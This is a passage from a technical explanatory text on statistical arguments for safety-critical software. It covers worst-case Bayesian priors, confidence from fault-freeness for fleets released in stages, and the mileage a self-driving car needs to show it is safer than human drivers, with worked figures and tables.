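A computer can find the pair by repeated substitution. For 4,602 demands without a failure, m = 46 and the three statements above, the calculation can start with R = 0.9901, the value under the uniform prior. The formula then gives q = 0.00043. Placing the points for that q lowers R to 0.980, which raises q to 0.00065 and lowers R to 0.971. After about eight rounds, the values settle at q = 0.0017 and R = 0.934. So if the assessor assumes only the three statements, the test that was just long enough under the uniform prior guarantees only a 93.4% chance of no failure in the next 46 demands. Salako and Muhammad report quick convergence in every case they tried, but they have not proved it for all problems of this kind.

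When failures have been observed, the least favourable prior still places the points around a value q as close to q as their intervals allow. This q is above the observed failure rate k ÷ n. There is now also a lower value, and points around it are placed as far from it as their intervals allow. Each point below this lower value therefore goes to the bottom of its interval, which is X = 0 in the lowest interval. Very good software would be more likely to survive in future, so the least favourable prior makes it so good that the observed failures almost rule it out.

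### How many tests the worst case requires

Salako and Muhammad then calculated how many demands would restore the 99.01% chance of surviving the next 46.

| Failures | Total demands, uniform prior | Total demands, worst case under the three statements | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 9,229 | about 61,100 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 27,734 | 147,800 | 5.3 |
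| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 | 5.3 |

For one failure, the paper gives 52,320 demands, but this appears to be an error. The theorem uses the smaller of two candidate values for the chance of survival, and that value reaches 99.01% only after about 61,100 demands.

When the software has not failed, the worst case requires ten times as many demands as the uniform prior. After several failures, it requires a little over five times as many. Under the Jeffreys prior, about 2,290 demands without a failure would be enough to accept the software.

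The amount of extra testing that worst-case priors require also varies with the claim. Under the uniform prior, the same 4,602 successes support a 90.2% chance of surviving 500 demands and an 82.2% chance of surviving 1,000. Under worst-case priors, these claims need 49,322 and 51,882 demands.

Moving the upper boundary from 0.0001 to 0.00002 reduces the requirement for 46 demands without a failure to 39,294, but moving it to 0.00001 raises the requirement to 40,440. With a lower boundary, the good software in the middle interval is better, but the uniform prior gives that interval less probability.

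### Where the tenfold cost comes from

If the assessor knew X exactly, X would have to be at most 0.000216 to give a 99.01% chance of surviving 46 demands. For a test of 46,861 demands, the worst-case prior puts 99.99% of its weight at 0.000238, just above this limit. Software with that X has only about one chance in 68,000 of passing the test. The value still keeps 89% of the posterior weight, because the prior odds against any lower value were about 10,000 to 1. Each success shifts the odds between 0.000238 and 0.0001 by only about 0.014%, so it takes tens of thousands of successes to overcome the prior.

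The uniform prior gives the same 99.99% probability to values above 0.0001, but only 0.09% lies between 0.0001 and 0.001. Nearly all of it falls on software so bad that a short test rules it out, as the thousand-demand example showed. An assessor who uses the uniform prior therefore assumes that inadequate software is nearly always very inadequate, and this assumption makes the short test sufficient.

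Suppose the assessor adds a fourth statement, also consistent with the uniform prior, that X has a 99.9% probability of being above 0.001. The worst case then requires about 12,950 failure-free demands instead of 46,861. The new statement makes the software look less reliable, but it shortens the test by almost three quarters because it implies that most of the bad software would fail often enough for testing to reveal it.

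Adding more boundaries brings the requirement closer to 4,602. As the intervals shrink, the position of the least favourable point within each one matters less, and the sums in the formula approach the integrals of ordinary Bayesian inference. By then the assessor has stated the whole prior and has to be able to defend all of it.

### When no amount of testing is enough

After a failure, the worst-case chance of surviving m more demands cannot exceed (1 − y)ᵐ, where y is the upper boundary of the second interval. The failure rules out the lowest interval, whose weight is at X = 0. As successes accumulate, the weight above y shrinks toward zero, leaving only the second interval, and the assessor's statements allow all of its weight to lie at y.

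With y = 0.0001, the limit for 46 demands is 99.54%, so the required 99.01% can be reached. With y = 0.0003, the limit is 98.63%, and a single failure makes the claim unattainable even if a billion successes follow. After a failure, the claim can be met only if y is below 0.000216.

The earlier result that one stated bound and one failure guarantee nothing is the extreme case. One bound makes only two intervals, and the second extends to X = 1, where the software always fails and has no chance of surviving. A useful guarantee therefore needs at least three intervals, and the middle one must cover software that is very reliable but not perfect. An assessor who also believes the software may be fault-free needs one more interval, because a failure rules out that possibility too.

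A cap of 98.63% looks absurd when a billion successes and one failure would persuade most people that X is close to one in a billion. Salako and Muhammad call this reaction misguided, because the calculation uses only the beliefs that the assessor has stated. They are right about the calculation, but a partial prior can leave out things that every assessor believes. No assessor is certain that X lies outside the range between 0.000001 and 0.0003. Adding a boundary at 0.0001, with any positive probability on the interval below it, raises the cap to 99.54%. A very small probability there lengthens the necessary test, but the test is no longer infinite.

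Each further failure requires many more successes for a similar reason. From the second failure on, the worst-case prior puts the probability of the middle interval at 0.000001. A failure is more than 200 times as likely at the inadequate value near 0.0002 as at 0.000001, and cancelling that factor takes roughly 25,000 successes. An assessor with grounds for a higher lower boundary, say 0.00001, would need fewer additional successes after each failure.

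### What the extra tests buy

A longer test excludes more bad software. The next table gives the chance that software with a known X passes the short test, which is long enough under the uniform prior, and the long test, which is long enough under the worst-case prior.

| True X | Chance of surviving 46 future demands | Chance of passing 4,602 tests | Chance of passing 46,861 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
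| 0.00001 | 99.95% | 96% | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 99.5% | 63% | 0.9% |
| 0.0003 | 98.6% | 25% | less than 1 in a million |
| 0.001 | 95.5% | 1% | practically 0 |

A quarter of the software that narrowly misses the requirement passes the short test, and almost none of it passes the long test. But the long test also rejects more than 99% of software with an X of 0.0001, which comfortably meets the requirement. Developers would have to build software about twenty times as reliable as the claim requires to have a good chance of passing the long test.

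Whether the extra test demands are justified depends on what the assessor has reason to expect. If developers often produce software that just misses its target, the short test is too weak and the extra demands improve safety. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence for the Quantitative Assessment*, argue that in safety-critical work it is safest to take a conservative view of what evidence shows unless there are scientific grounds for doing otherwise. On that view, the assessor should require the extra demands until someone produces such grounds.

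The three statements in this comparison have no such grounds either. Salako and Muhammad took them from the uniform prior so that the two methods could be compared, and no evidence about any real program supports odds of 10,000 to 1 against an X of 0.0001 or less. Much of the 46,861 comes from an extreme pessimism that nobody holds.

If the expert has evidence for being 90% confident that X is at most 0.0001, and says nothing about the other 10%, 316 demands without a failure are enough to guarantee the same 99.01% in the worst case. That is less than a tenth of what the uniform prior requires, even though the calculation assumes the worst about everything the expert left unsaid. The reduction depends entirely on the 90%. If one of the 316 demands fails, the single bound guarantees nothing, however long the test continues, while an assessor using the uniform prior would accept the software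 after 9,229 demands.

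## A small fleet released in stages

An assessor may have grounds for some confidence that the system is fault-free and will never fail, which is a stronger belief than confidence in a bound such as 0.0001. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) shows what an assessor can guarantee from only this belief and a period of failure-free operation. The result later became the basis of a method for deciding how quickly a company may put a new type of vehicle into service.

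### Claims about a period of operation

The claim here is that the system will complete its next m miles without failure, rather than that its failure rate is below some p. Littlewood and Wright preferred this kind of claim for protection software, and it also suits a small fleet. A dozen vehicles cover a modest distance in a year, so it is far easier to support a claim that they will complete the year without failure than a claim that their rate is one death per 100 million miles.

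If the probability that a system is fault-free is P0, its chance of surviving a period of any length is at least P0. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a system that will face 10,000 demands in its life. To be 90% sure that it will never fail, an assessor could show that X is at most about 0.00001, or could justify 90% confidence that the system has no faults. The confidence that it has no faults still holds in a new use where some demands are more frequent, provided that no new kinds of demand appear.

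Confidence that a system has no faults is rarely enough by itself. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire life of all aircraft of a type. 90% confidence that a system has no faults might satisfy the literal wording, but few people would board if the other 10% could mean a 1% chance of catastrophe on each flight. The assessor also needs evidence about how unreliable the system could be if it does have faults, and failure-free operation supplies that evidence.

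### The worst faulty system

Suppose the system has run for n miles without failing. The assessor's only prior belief is P0, and the remaining probability, 1 − P0, covers every possible faulty system. As in the earlier cases, the least favourable prior puts all of that remainder at a single failure probability q. A fault-free system survives any distance, and a faulty one survives n miles with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the chance of surviving m more miles is

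R = [P0 + (1 − P0)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] ÷ [P0 + (1 − P0)(1 − q)ⁿ]

R is lowest at an intermediate q, where a faulty system may well pass the first n miles and still fail later.

The case m = n, in which the system has to run as far again as it has already run, has a simple solution. Write s for (1 − q)ⁿ, the chance that the faulty system passes the first n miles. Then

R = [P0 + (1 − P0)s²] ÷ [P0 + (1 − P0)s]

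Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − P0)s² + 2·P0·s − P0 = 0, whose positive solution is s = √P0 ÷ (1 + √P0). At that point R equals 2s, so the guaranteed chance of survival is

R = 2√P0 ÷ (1 + √P0)

With P0 = 0.9 this is 97.4%, and with P0 = 0.5 it is 82.8%. For P0 = 0.9, the worst faulty system has a 48.7% chance of passing the first n miles. After a system passes, the probability that it is faulty drops from 10% to 5.1%. A faulty system would fail in the next n miles with probability 51.3%, so the remaining risk is 5.1% of 51.3%, or 2.6%.

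The answer does not depend on n, the number of miles. For n = 1,000 the worst q is about 0.00072, and for n = 1,000,000 it is a thousand times smaller, but in both cases the faulty system has a 48.7% chance of passing. The assessor has said nothing about the size of q, so a distance is long or short only relative to the distance already driven. For other values of m, (1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ is s raised to the power 1 + m/n, so the guarantee depends only on P0 and the ratio of m to n.

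| P0 | m = n/10 | m = n | m = 5n | m = 10n | No limit on m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 48% | 21% | 16% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 97.4% | 82.8% | 65% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 99.6% | 97.4% | 94.0% | 92.7% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 99.96% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99% |

A uniform prior over all values of X gives (n + 1) ÷ (2n + 1) for m = n, which is just over 50%. This agrees with the even chance that Littlewood and Strigini derived for an observer with almost no prior belief. In the worst-case calculation, a P0 of 11% is enough to reach 50%. The uniform prior gives a lower figure than most rows of the table because it assigns no probability to X being exactly zero.

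The uniform prior has the opposite effect when the assessor uses it only for the faulty case. Suppose P0 is 0.5 and the assessor spreads the other half of the probability evenly over all values of X from 0 to 1. After 1,000 miles without failure, the chance of surviving the next 1,000 is 99.95%, compared with a guarantee of 82.8%. The estimated risk is more than 300 times lower because, under the uniform prior, nearly all bad systems are again very bad. Strigini and Povyakalo call the apparent caution of this prior deceptive.

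If P0 is zero, the guarantee is also zero, however long the record is. The least favourable prior can then put all its weight on systems that fail on almost every mile. Such systems would almost never produce a clean record, but Bayes' rule can't shift weight away from them when the prior includes no system that explains the record better. With any positive P0, the prior would include one.

### How each safe stage supports the next

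An aircraft type may make 10⁸ flights or more over its lifetime, while flight tests before certification may amount to about a thousand. With m/n that large, the tests barely raise the guarantee above P0. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, point out that certifiers initially need enough confidence only for perhaps the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, rather than for the type's whole life. If those months pass safely, those flights are added to n and support a prediction for the next six months with a larger fleet. Rushby and colleagues suggest that this explains how aircraft software certification works in practice, and they proposed asking certifiers whether the explanation is plausible.

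*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) turns the idea into a rule for releasing self-driving vehicles. The decision maker first fixes the required chance of no mishap, say 95%. For a given P0, the formula for R then gives the largest ratio k = m/n at which the guarantee still reaches 95%. The fleet may therefore drive a further distance of up to k times what it has already driven, called the confidence horizon. Each safe mile extends this distance by k miles.

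The next table gives the P0 required for several horizons. Its second column converts k into calendar time for a fleet that grows by the same number of vehicles every month.

| Horizon k, as a multiple of past operation | Horizon in calendar time, as a multiple of time so far, with steady growth | P0 for 90% | P0 for 95% | P0 for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
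| 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 2.32 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 9.05 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

To make a prediction for a period a hundred times longer than the record, the assessor needs a P0 nearly equal to the required confidence, so the record adds almost nothing. The method is most useful for predictions over short periods, where a P0 of 0.82 is enough for 95% confidence.

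The horizons in the calendar column are shorter because a growing fleet covers the same number of miles in less time. If vehicles enter service at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time. Multiplying total operation by k + 1 then multiplies the elapsed time by only √(k + 1), so the horizon in calendar time is √(k + 1) − 1 times the time so far. This holds for any production rate, provided the rate stays constant. If a producer doubles output after five years, with k = 5, the horizon at that moment shortens from 7.2 years to 5.8.

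Bishop and colleagues work through the example of a fleet of special vehicles for a controlled site such as a mine or factory, with P0 = 0.92 and a requirement of 95%, which gives k = 5. Five vehicles run for 24 months. After four safe months, the horizon covers the other 20 months of the pilot. By the end, the fleet has accumulated 120 vehicle-months, which support 600 more. Five vehicles would take ten years to complete those 600 vehicle-months, but if the factory added ten vehicles a month, the growing fleet would complete them in about ten months.

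That may leave a regulator too little time to review the evidence. If the factory instead adds three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month afterwards, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. It then lengthens as safe operation accumulates. After about 13 years, roughly a third of the way through the fleet's life, it extends beyond the retirement of the last vehicle, on the authors' assumptions about production and retirement.

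The 95% applies to each horizon separately, but the 5% risks do not add up without limit over many stages, because a fault-free system survives all of them. With P0 = 0.92, the chance that a mishap ever happens is at most 8%. Multiplying the guarantees for successive stages would eventually give a chance of survival below 92%, because the calculation assumes a different worst-case q at each stage, although the system has only one q.

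The scheme is sensitive to P0. If the assessor uses 0.92 when the evidence justifies only 0.5, the guaranteed chance of a safe stage for k = 5 is 65% instead of 95%. A company's record with similar earlier products may support its P0, although even a long clean history cannot prove that those products were fault-free.

The method also assumes that X stays the same from one stage to the next. The vehicles, their tasks and their surroundings must not change in ways that affect safety, and the miles driven so far must be a fair sample of the miles to come. Summer driving does not represent winter driving, and a single test car cannot cover all the regions where the later fleet will operate. Bishop and colleagues think these conditions may well hold in a mine or factory, where engineers avoid changing safety-critical functions. Developers of road cars, however, update their software often, and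 each expansion may bring new roads. After such a change, the earlier miles count in full as evidence only if the assessor can show that the system has not become less safe. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) studies how much they should count when this is uncertain.

### The risk in the first stage

Before the first mile, n is zero and the guarantee is P0. For the fleet in the mine, P0 is 92%, so the pilot begins with a possible risk of 8%, above the required limit of 5%. The calculation meets the requirement only after some safe operation, so somebody has to accept the initial risk on other grounds.

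Shortening the first stage does not lower the 8%, because the worst possible faulty system fails immediately. It helps only if the assessor can also put an upper limit on a faulty system's failure rate. If P0 = 0.9, and simulation and track tests justify certainty that even a faulty vehicle fails no more than once in 1,000 miles on average, the risk is at most about 1% in a first stage of 100 miles and 6% in one of 1,000 miles. A small fleet also limits the harm from a serious design fault, which these figures do not measure. The operator can withdraw five vehicles after the first accident, before thousands with the same fault are in use.

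An assessor needs strong evidence to set a limit on how bad a verified system could be. Bishop and colleagues recall two systems that developers had verified at great expense. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

Doubt of this kind also accounts for most of the risk on the next mission alone, as in the earlier airliner example, and safe operation reduces that risk slowly. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) calculate in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* that an assessor with 80% confidence in a bound of 10⁻⁵ needs about 1,000 accident-free missions before the worst-case risk on the next one falls to 10⁻⁴.

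### After one failure

A single failure proves that the system has a fault. All the probability then belongs to the faulty case, about which the assessor has stated nothing, so the guarantee drops to zero even after a million safe miles.

Strigini and Povyakalo defend this as a correct description of how people treat critical products. Operators normally take a system out of service if it fails after earning a reputation for being practically free of design faults. They may repair it, which creates a new product that needs a new prior, or show that the cause was not a design fault. They may also find that the fault is real but rarely causes trouble. In each case they abandon the original argument for the system's safety.

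Discarding all confidence after one accident is reasonable in early operation. If the target is one serious accident in 10⁸ kilometres, a car that meets it has only a 0.1% chance of an accident in its first 10⁵ kilometres, so an accident that early is a strong warning. But the same car has about a 10% chance of an accident by 10⁷ kilometres and about a 50% chance by 7 × 10⁷. A large fleet of acceptable cars will have accidents, and after the first one the assessor can no longer use the method to distinguish acceptable cars from bad ones. Bishop and colleagues concede that the method is inadequate at that point. Ordinary statistics can estimate the rate once there have been many accidents, but Bishop and colleagues leave the period with only one or a few accidents for further work. The remedy in the previous section, a prior with more intervals, requires beliefs about faulty systems that this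 assessor does not have.

Much also depends on what counts as a mishap. Safety engineers would prefer to count every event that could have led to an accident, including near misses. With such a broad definition, failures are recorded sooner and it is harder to believe that the cars are fault-free. If only deaths count, dangerous cars may go a long time without a recorded mishap.

### When nobody can believe in fault-freeness

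A positive P0 is plausible for a simple function, such as a separate safety subsystem that does little more than detect a fixed obstacle with a laser sensor and brake. Bishop and colleagues think engineers could justify a high probability that such a subsystem is free of dangerous faults in a mine or factory. They do not expect this for cars on public roads, where a car that brakes for every possible hazard would be useless. The main driving functions are complex and rely on machine learning, so P0 for them and the resulting guarantee may both be close to zero.

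They therefore replace fault-freeness with "effective fault-freeness". The assessor states a probability θ that X is at most a very small ε. This is the same kind of single confidence bound as in the Sizewell B case, but with a much smaller ε. A system with X = ε is practically as good as a fault-free one over a period short enough that it would almost certainly survive, so θ can replace P0 for that period.

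The cost of this substitution is easy to calculate exactly. In the worst case, the probability θ sits at ε. Taking a factor of (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺ᵐ out of the numerator of R and (1 − ε)ⁿ out of the denominator leaves the formula for a fault-free system, with (1 − q) ÷ (1 − ε) in place of 1 − q. The guarantee is therefore

(guarantee with P0 = θ) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

The extra factor depends only on the distance ahead, m, so past operation does not improve it. In the earlier example with θ = 0.9 and ε = 0.0001, the guaranteed chance of surviving 10,000 demands after 4,602 successes was 35.2%. This is the product of 95.8%, which accounts for doubt about whether the bound holds, and 36.8%, the chance of surviving 10,000 demands if the failure probability equals ε. The second factor is low because an ε of 0.0001 means an average of one failure in 10,000 demands.

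Bishop and colleagues apply the idea to test cars on public roads. The decision maker is 80% confident that the accident rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per kilometre, close to the death rate in human driving, and requires a 90% chance of no accident. The table gives k = 3. One car drives 10,000 kilometres in the first month, three cars each drive that distance in the second month, and nine do so in the third. The fleet has then completed 13 vehicle-months, which support another 39, or 4.3 months for nine cars. Bishop and colleagues consider the approximation acceptable for about the first 100 vehicle-months, or a million kilometres. Over that distance, a rate of 10⁻⁸ adds a risk of 1%, which is small compared with the 10% that the decision maker accepts.

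The first month does not meet the requirement, because there is no earlier driving to count and the guarantee is only 80%. The later guarantees do not rule out a very unsafe car. After the 13 vehicle-months, the worst case for the next 39 still includes a 13% probability that the car has an accident about every 260,000 kilometres, nearly 400 times the rate in the stated bound. Cars that unsafe would have about a 78% chance of at least one accident in those 39 vehicle-months. A decision maker can still reasonably continue a small trial, because the resulting risk of an accident is about 10% (78% of 13%), which they have already accepted. The trial adds little support for the conclusion that the cars are about as safe as human drivers, because confidence in that was 80% before the trial began and has risen only to about 87%.

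A growing fleet reaches the horizon quickly. A thousand cars each driving 10,000 kilometres a month cover 10⁷ kilometres, and the factor (1 − ε)ᵐ for that month is 90.5%. Even an assessor who was certain of the bound would have almost no room for any other risk. To continue, the developers must lower ε or justify a more detailed prior near zero, and they need evidence beyond the miles already driven to do either. Bishop and colleagues suggest that continued simulation and verification during the trial could supply it, but how far this could extend the horizon for a road-car fleet is an open question.

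## A self-driving car tested on public roads

A prediction about the next few months suits a small trial. For a large fleet, regulators and the public want to know whether the cars kill people less often than human drivers do. The claim must then be a bound on X, the probability of a fatal accident in one mile, that holds however far the cars drive.

### The RAND study

The best-known estimate of the miles needed comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. It starts from the 32,719 road deaths in the United States in 2013. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so this is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the bound p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile.

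They first asked how far the cars must drive without a death to give 95% classical confidence that X is below p. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would complete n miles without a death with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3.0 ÷ p

or 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

Kalra and Paddock treat this as a minimum, because real cars will have fatal accidents. To estimate a death rate like the human one to within 20%, the same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years and involve about 96 deaths. If the cars are really 20% safer than human drivers, a test of about 5 billion miles has a 50% chance of showing that they are safer at all, and one of 11 billion miles has an 80% chance. The human rate also changes over time, and was 1.73 deaths per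 100 million miles in 1994. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and need other kinds of evidence.

On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly, because 100,000 cars driving for an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that RAND was asking how a company could justify mass operation before it begins, and a fleet of 100,000 cars could drive only after someone had allowed mass operation. Strigini's own reservation is that RAND's calculation considers only a car's mileage, whereas nobody would develop a car without precautions that give some confidence in its safety before it reaches the road.

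### A target, confidence in it and a floor

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, repeated RAND's calculation with a partial prior. Zhao and colleagues extended the work in 2020. For this calculation, both papers assume that the car and its driving conditions do not change. The assessor states two things:

- with probability θ, X is at most ε, the death rate that the developers aimed for;
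- X is certainly no lower than a floor, written f here.

In the example, ε is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, a hundredth of the human rate. The floor is 10⁻¹⁵, because a tyre or engine can fail on a motorway even if the software is perfect. The confidence θ, which might come from simulation or from verifying a simple safety subsystem, is set to 0.9 and then to 0.1.

The prior that gives the claim its lowest posterior probability always puts all its weight on two points, and finding it takes three steps. First, all of the doubtful weight, 1 − θ, goes above p, because any of it between ε and p would support the claim. Second, the weight θ goes at the point between f and ε where the test record is least likely. Third, the doubtful weight goes at the point above p where the record is most likely.

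If nobody has died, the record is less likely the higher X is. The weight θ therefore sits at ε, and the doubtful weight sits just above p. The guaranteed confidence is

c = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

It is easier to solve this for n in terms of odds. Before the test, the odds in favour of the good car are θ to 1 − θ. Each mile without a death multiplies them by (1 − ε) ÷ (1 − p), which is very close to 1 + (p − ε). The test has to raise the odds to c to 1 − c, so

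n ≈ [ln((1 − θ)/θ) + ln(c/(1 − c))] ÷ (p − ε)

The first logarithm measures how far the assessor's prior odds are from even, and the second how strong a conclusion the assessor wants.

### Miles without a death

For the human death rate and 95% confidence, the formula gives these distances.

| Prior confidence θ that X ≤ ε | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 476 million |
| 0.3 | 351 million |
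| 0.5 | 273 million |
| 0.7 | 194 million |
| 0.9 | 69 million |
| 0.95 | none |

RAND's figure of 275 million miles corresponds to a θ of about 0.49. The two methods give similar figures near even odds because they then set almost the same test. An assessor who starts at even odds and wants to reach 19 to 1 needs a record about 19 times as likely for the good car as for one at the human rate, and a car at the human rate would pass RAND's test one time in 20. When θ is above 0.49, the worst-case method requires fewer miles than RAND's, even though it assumes the worst about everything the assessor has not stated.

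The saving is therefore valid only if the evidence supports the value chosen for θ. If the assessor uses 0.9 when the evidence supports only 0.5, 69 million miles guarantee 68% confidence instead of 95%. According to the 2019 paper, justifying prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from cars is an unsolved problem.

The target ε matters much less than θ, as long as ε is well below p. If the developers aimed for a car ten times as safe as a human driver instead of a hundred times, a θ of 0.9 would require 76 million miles instead of 69 million. But an assessor may well have more confidence in the easier target, and with a θ of 0.92, 51 million miles would be enough. An ambitious ε can therefore increase the miles required if the assessor has to state a lower θ for it.

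However, ε limits what the assessor can claim. If p is below ε, all of the weight θ could lie between p and ε under the stated beliefs, where it counts against the claim, so the guaranteed confidence is zero however many miles the car drives. Even for bounds slightly above ε, the required distances are very long. With θ = 0.9, the worst-case method needs more miles than RAND's for any bound less than about a third above ε. To support a bound below ε, the assessor has to justify some confidence in a lower figure before the test.

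Testing is short when the reliability requirement is modest. For vehicles on farms or industrial sites, Zhao and colleagues consider an ε of 10⁻⁴ and a bound of 10⁻³. With θ = 0.9, these values require about 830 tests, the same number as the two-point prior in the first section.

### After one death or many

Zhao and colleagues also calculated the miles needed when people have died during the test, for one death and for 43. The first column of figures in this table repeats the case with no deaths for comparison.

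| Method | No deaths, X ≤ 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 death, X ≤ 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ | 43 deaths, X ≤ 8.72 × 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, as published | 275 million | 243 million | 4.97 billion |
| Uniform prior | 275 million | 1.15 billion | 6.40 billion |
| Jeffreys prior | 176 million | 948 million | 6.33 billion |
| Worst case, θ = 0.9 | 69 million | 3.88 billion | 78.9 billion |

With no deaths, the worst case needs a quarter as many miles as the uniform prior. With one death it needs more than three times as many, and with 43 deaths it needs twelve times as many.

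The classical row does not answer the same question as the others. Its two figures with deaths come from a RAND formula,

n = p × [1.645 ÷ (h − p)]²

where h is the human rate, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. This is the distance after which cars with a true rate of p would be expected to show that their rate is below h. The other rows give the distance needed to show that the rate is below p itself, which is a stronger claim. The number of deaths in each column is simply the number that the formula leads one to expect, which also explains the odd-looking bound of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹.

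For one death, the formula does not support even the weaker claim, because it relies on a normal approximation that Kalra and Paddock recommend only for more than 30 expected failures. The exact classical method, applied to one death in 243 million miles, gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.95 × 10⁻⁸, nearly twice the human rate. Showing that X is below the human rate would take 435 million miles with only one death.

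The correct classical figures for the table are almost the same as those for the uniform prior, because the two methods differ by one test whatever the number of failures. The published table makes the worst case look 16 times as demanding as the classical method in both columns. When both methods are applied to the same question, the ratios are about 3.4 and 12.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the difference serves public safety, because their method brings no hidden optimistic assumption into the prior. But much of the difference comes from the floor, f = 10⁻¹⁵. A record that includes a death is least likely for a car that almost never kills anyone, so the worst case moves the weight θ from ε down to f. For the claim that X is below the human rate, one death then multiplies the odds against the good car by p ÷ f, or 10.9 million. If the weight had stayed at ε, the factor would have been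 100.

It takes about 1.5 billion further miles to cancel a factor of 10.9 million, and 430 million to cancel a factor of 100. The requirement for this claim after one death therefore depends mainly on the floor:

| Lowest value of X that the assessor considers possible | Miles needed with one death, θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.56 billion |
| 10⁻¹² | 922 million |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 711 million |
| 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ (equal to ε) | 496 million |

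Without a floor, no distance would be enough, which is the earlier result for a single stated bound and a single failure. A floor of 10⁻¹⁵ is a defensible limit on what engineering can achieve, but few people would expect a good car to come near it.

Suppose the assessor can split the 90% confidence equally between X lying from a tenth of ε to ε and X being lower still. If one person dies during the test, the car must then drive 767 million miles instead of 1.56 billion. If nobody dies, this extra belief changes almost nothing, so it is easy to overlook until a death occurs. Like a restriction on the prior's shape, it counts only if the assessor states it before the test.

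With 43 deaths, the worst case requires 78.9 billion miles, by which point the observed rate is one-sixteenth of the bound that the assessor wants to claim. A standard statistical analysis would have supported the claim after far fewer miles. The worst-case prior gives probability only to rates at the floor and just above p, and 43 deaths are so improbable at the floor that a rate just above p remains the better explanation until the mileage is very large. Most assessors would give some probability to rates in between, and with that many deaths they can estimate the rate reasonably well from the record alone. The two stated beliefs were designed for records with very few failures and are poorly suited to this one.

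### Making up for one death

Suppose a company has driven n₁ miles without a death and has claimed the tightest bound that record supports at 95% confidence. Then one of its cars kills someone. The company finds no design fault, attributes the death to bad luck, and asks to continue testing the same car until it can make the same claim again. The 2019 paper mentions the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona as a recent example of such an accident. The formula gives the following figures with θ = 0.9 and the original floor.

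| Miles before the death | Bound established | Further miles needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 billion |
| 1 billion | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 16 billion |
| 20 billion | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 66 billion |
| 98 billion | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.9 billion |
| no limit | approaches ε | 9.2 billion |

A longer record supports a tighter bound, which takes more miles to restore after a death. The mileage needed falls again only once the record reaches tens of billions of miles. By then the bound is so close to ε that a death is almost as likely for a car that meets the target as for one that just misses the bound. Zhao and colleagues prove that the mileage needed approaches 1/ε, here 9.2 billion miles, as the record grows, whatever the values of θ and c. Shorter records can require several times as much, so this limit is not a ceiling, although they call it one.

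Under a uniform prior, a company that has just reached the human rate would need only another 160 million miles to make up for one death. In practice, the company may not be able to continue. The 2019 paper points out that a fatal accident may force a redesign, and the earlier miles would then be evidence about a design no longer in use.

### Using the wrong worst case

The earlier warning against reusing a worst-case prior for a different claim applies to cars too, and the errors can be large. A car with X just above p is hard to detect in a test but hardly more dangerous than a human driver, so the worst-case prior for a bound gives an expected death rate that is far too low.

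If θ = 0.9 and the car has driven a million miles without a death, putting the doubtful 10% just above the human rate gives an expected value of X of 1.2 × 10⁻⁹, which makes the car look about nine times as safe as a human driver. The prior that is worst for the expected value puts the doubtful 10% at roughly one death per million miles. It gives an expected value of 3.9 × 10⁻⁸, which is more than three times the human rate and 33 times the figure from the wrong prior.

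The reverse mistake, using the worst-case prior for the expected value to judge the bound, can be just as serious. As the miles accumulate, that prior's doubtful weight moves towards a rate of zero. With θ = 0.1, it drops below the human rate after about 195 million miles. From then on, the prior has no weight above the bound, so an assessor who uses it will be 100% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. The correct worst case gives 49% confidence at 200 million miles and does not reach 95% until 476 million.

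Zhao and colleagues plot both mistakes over a range of distances and stress that the error is always optimistic. The correct prior is the worst case, so by definition it gives the least favourable answer that the stated beliefs allow. Any other prior consistent with those beliefs gives the same answer or a more favourable one. The two priors agree only at the distance where both put the doubtful weight in the same place.

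### What Waymo's mileage can support

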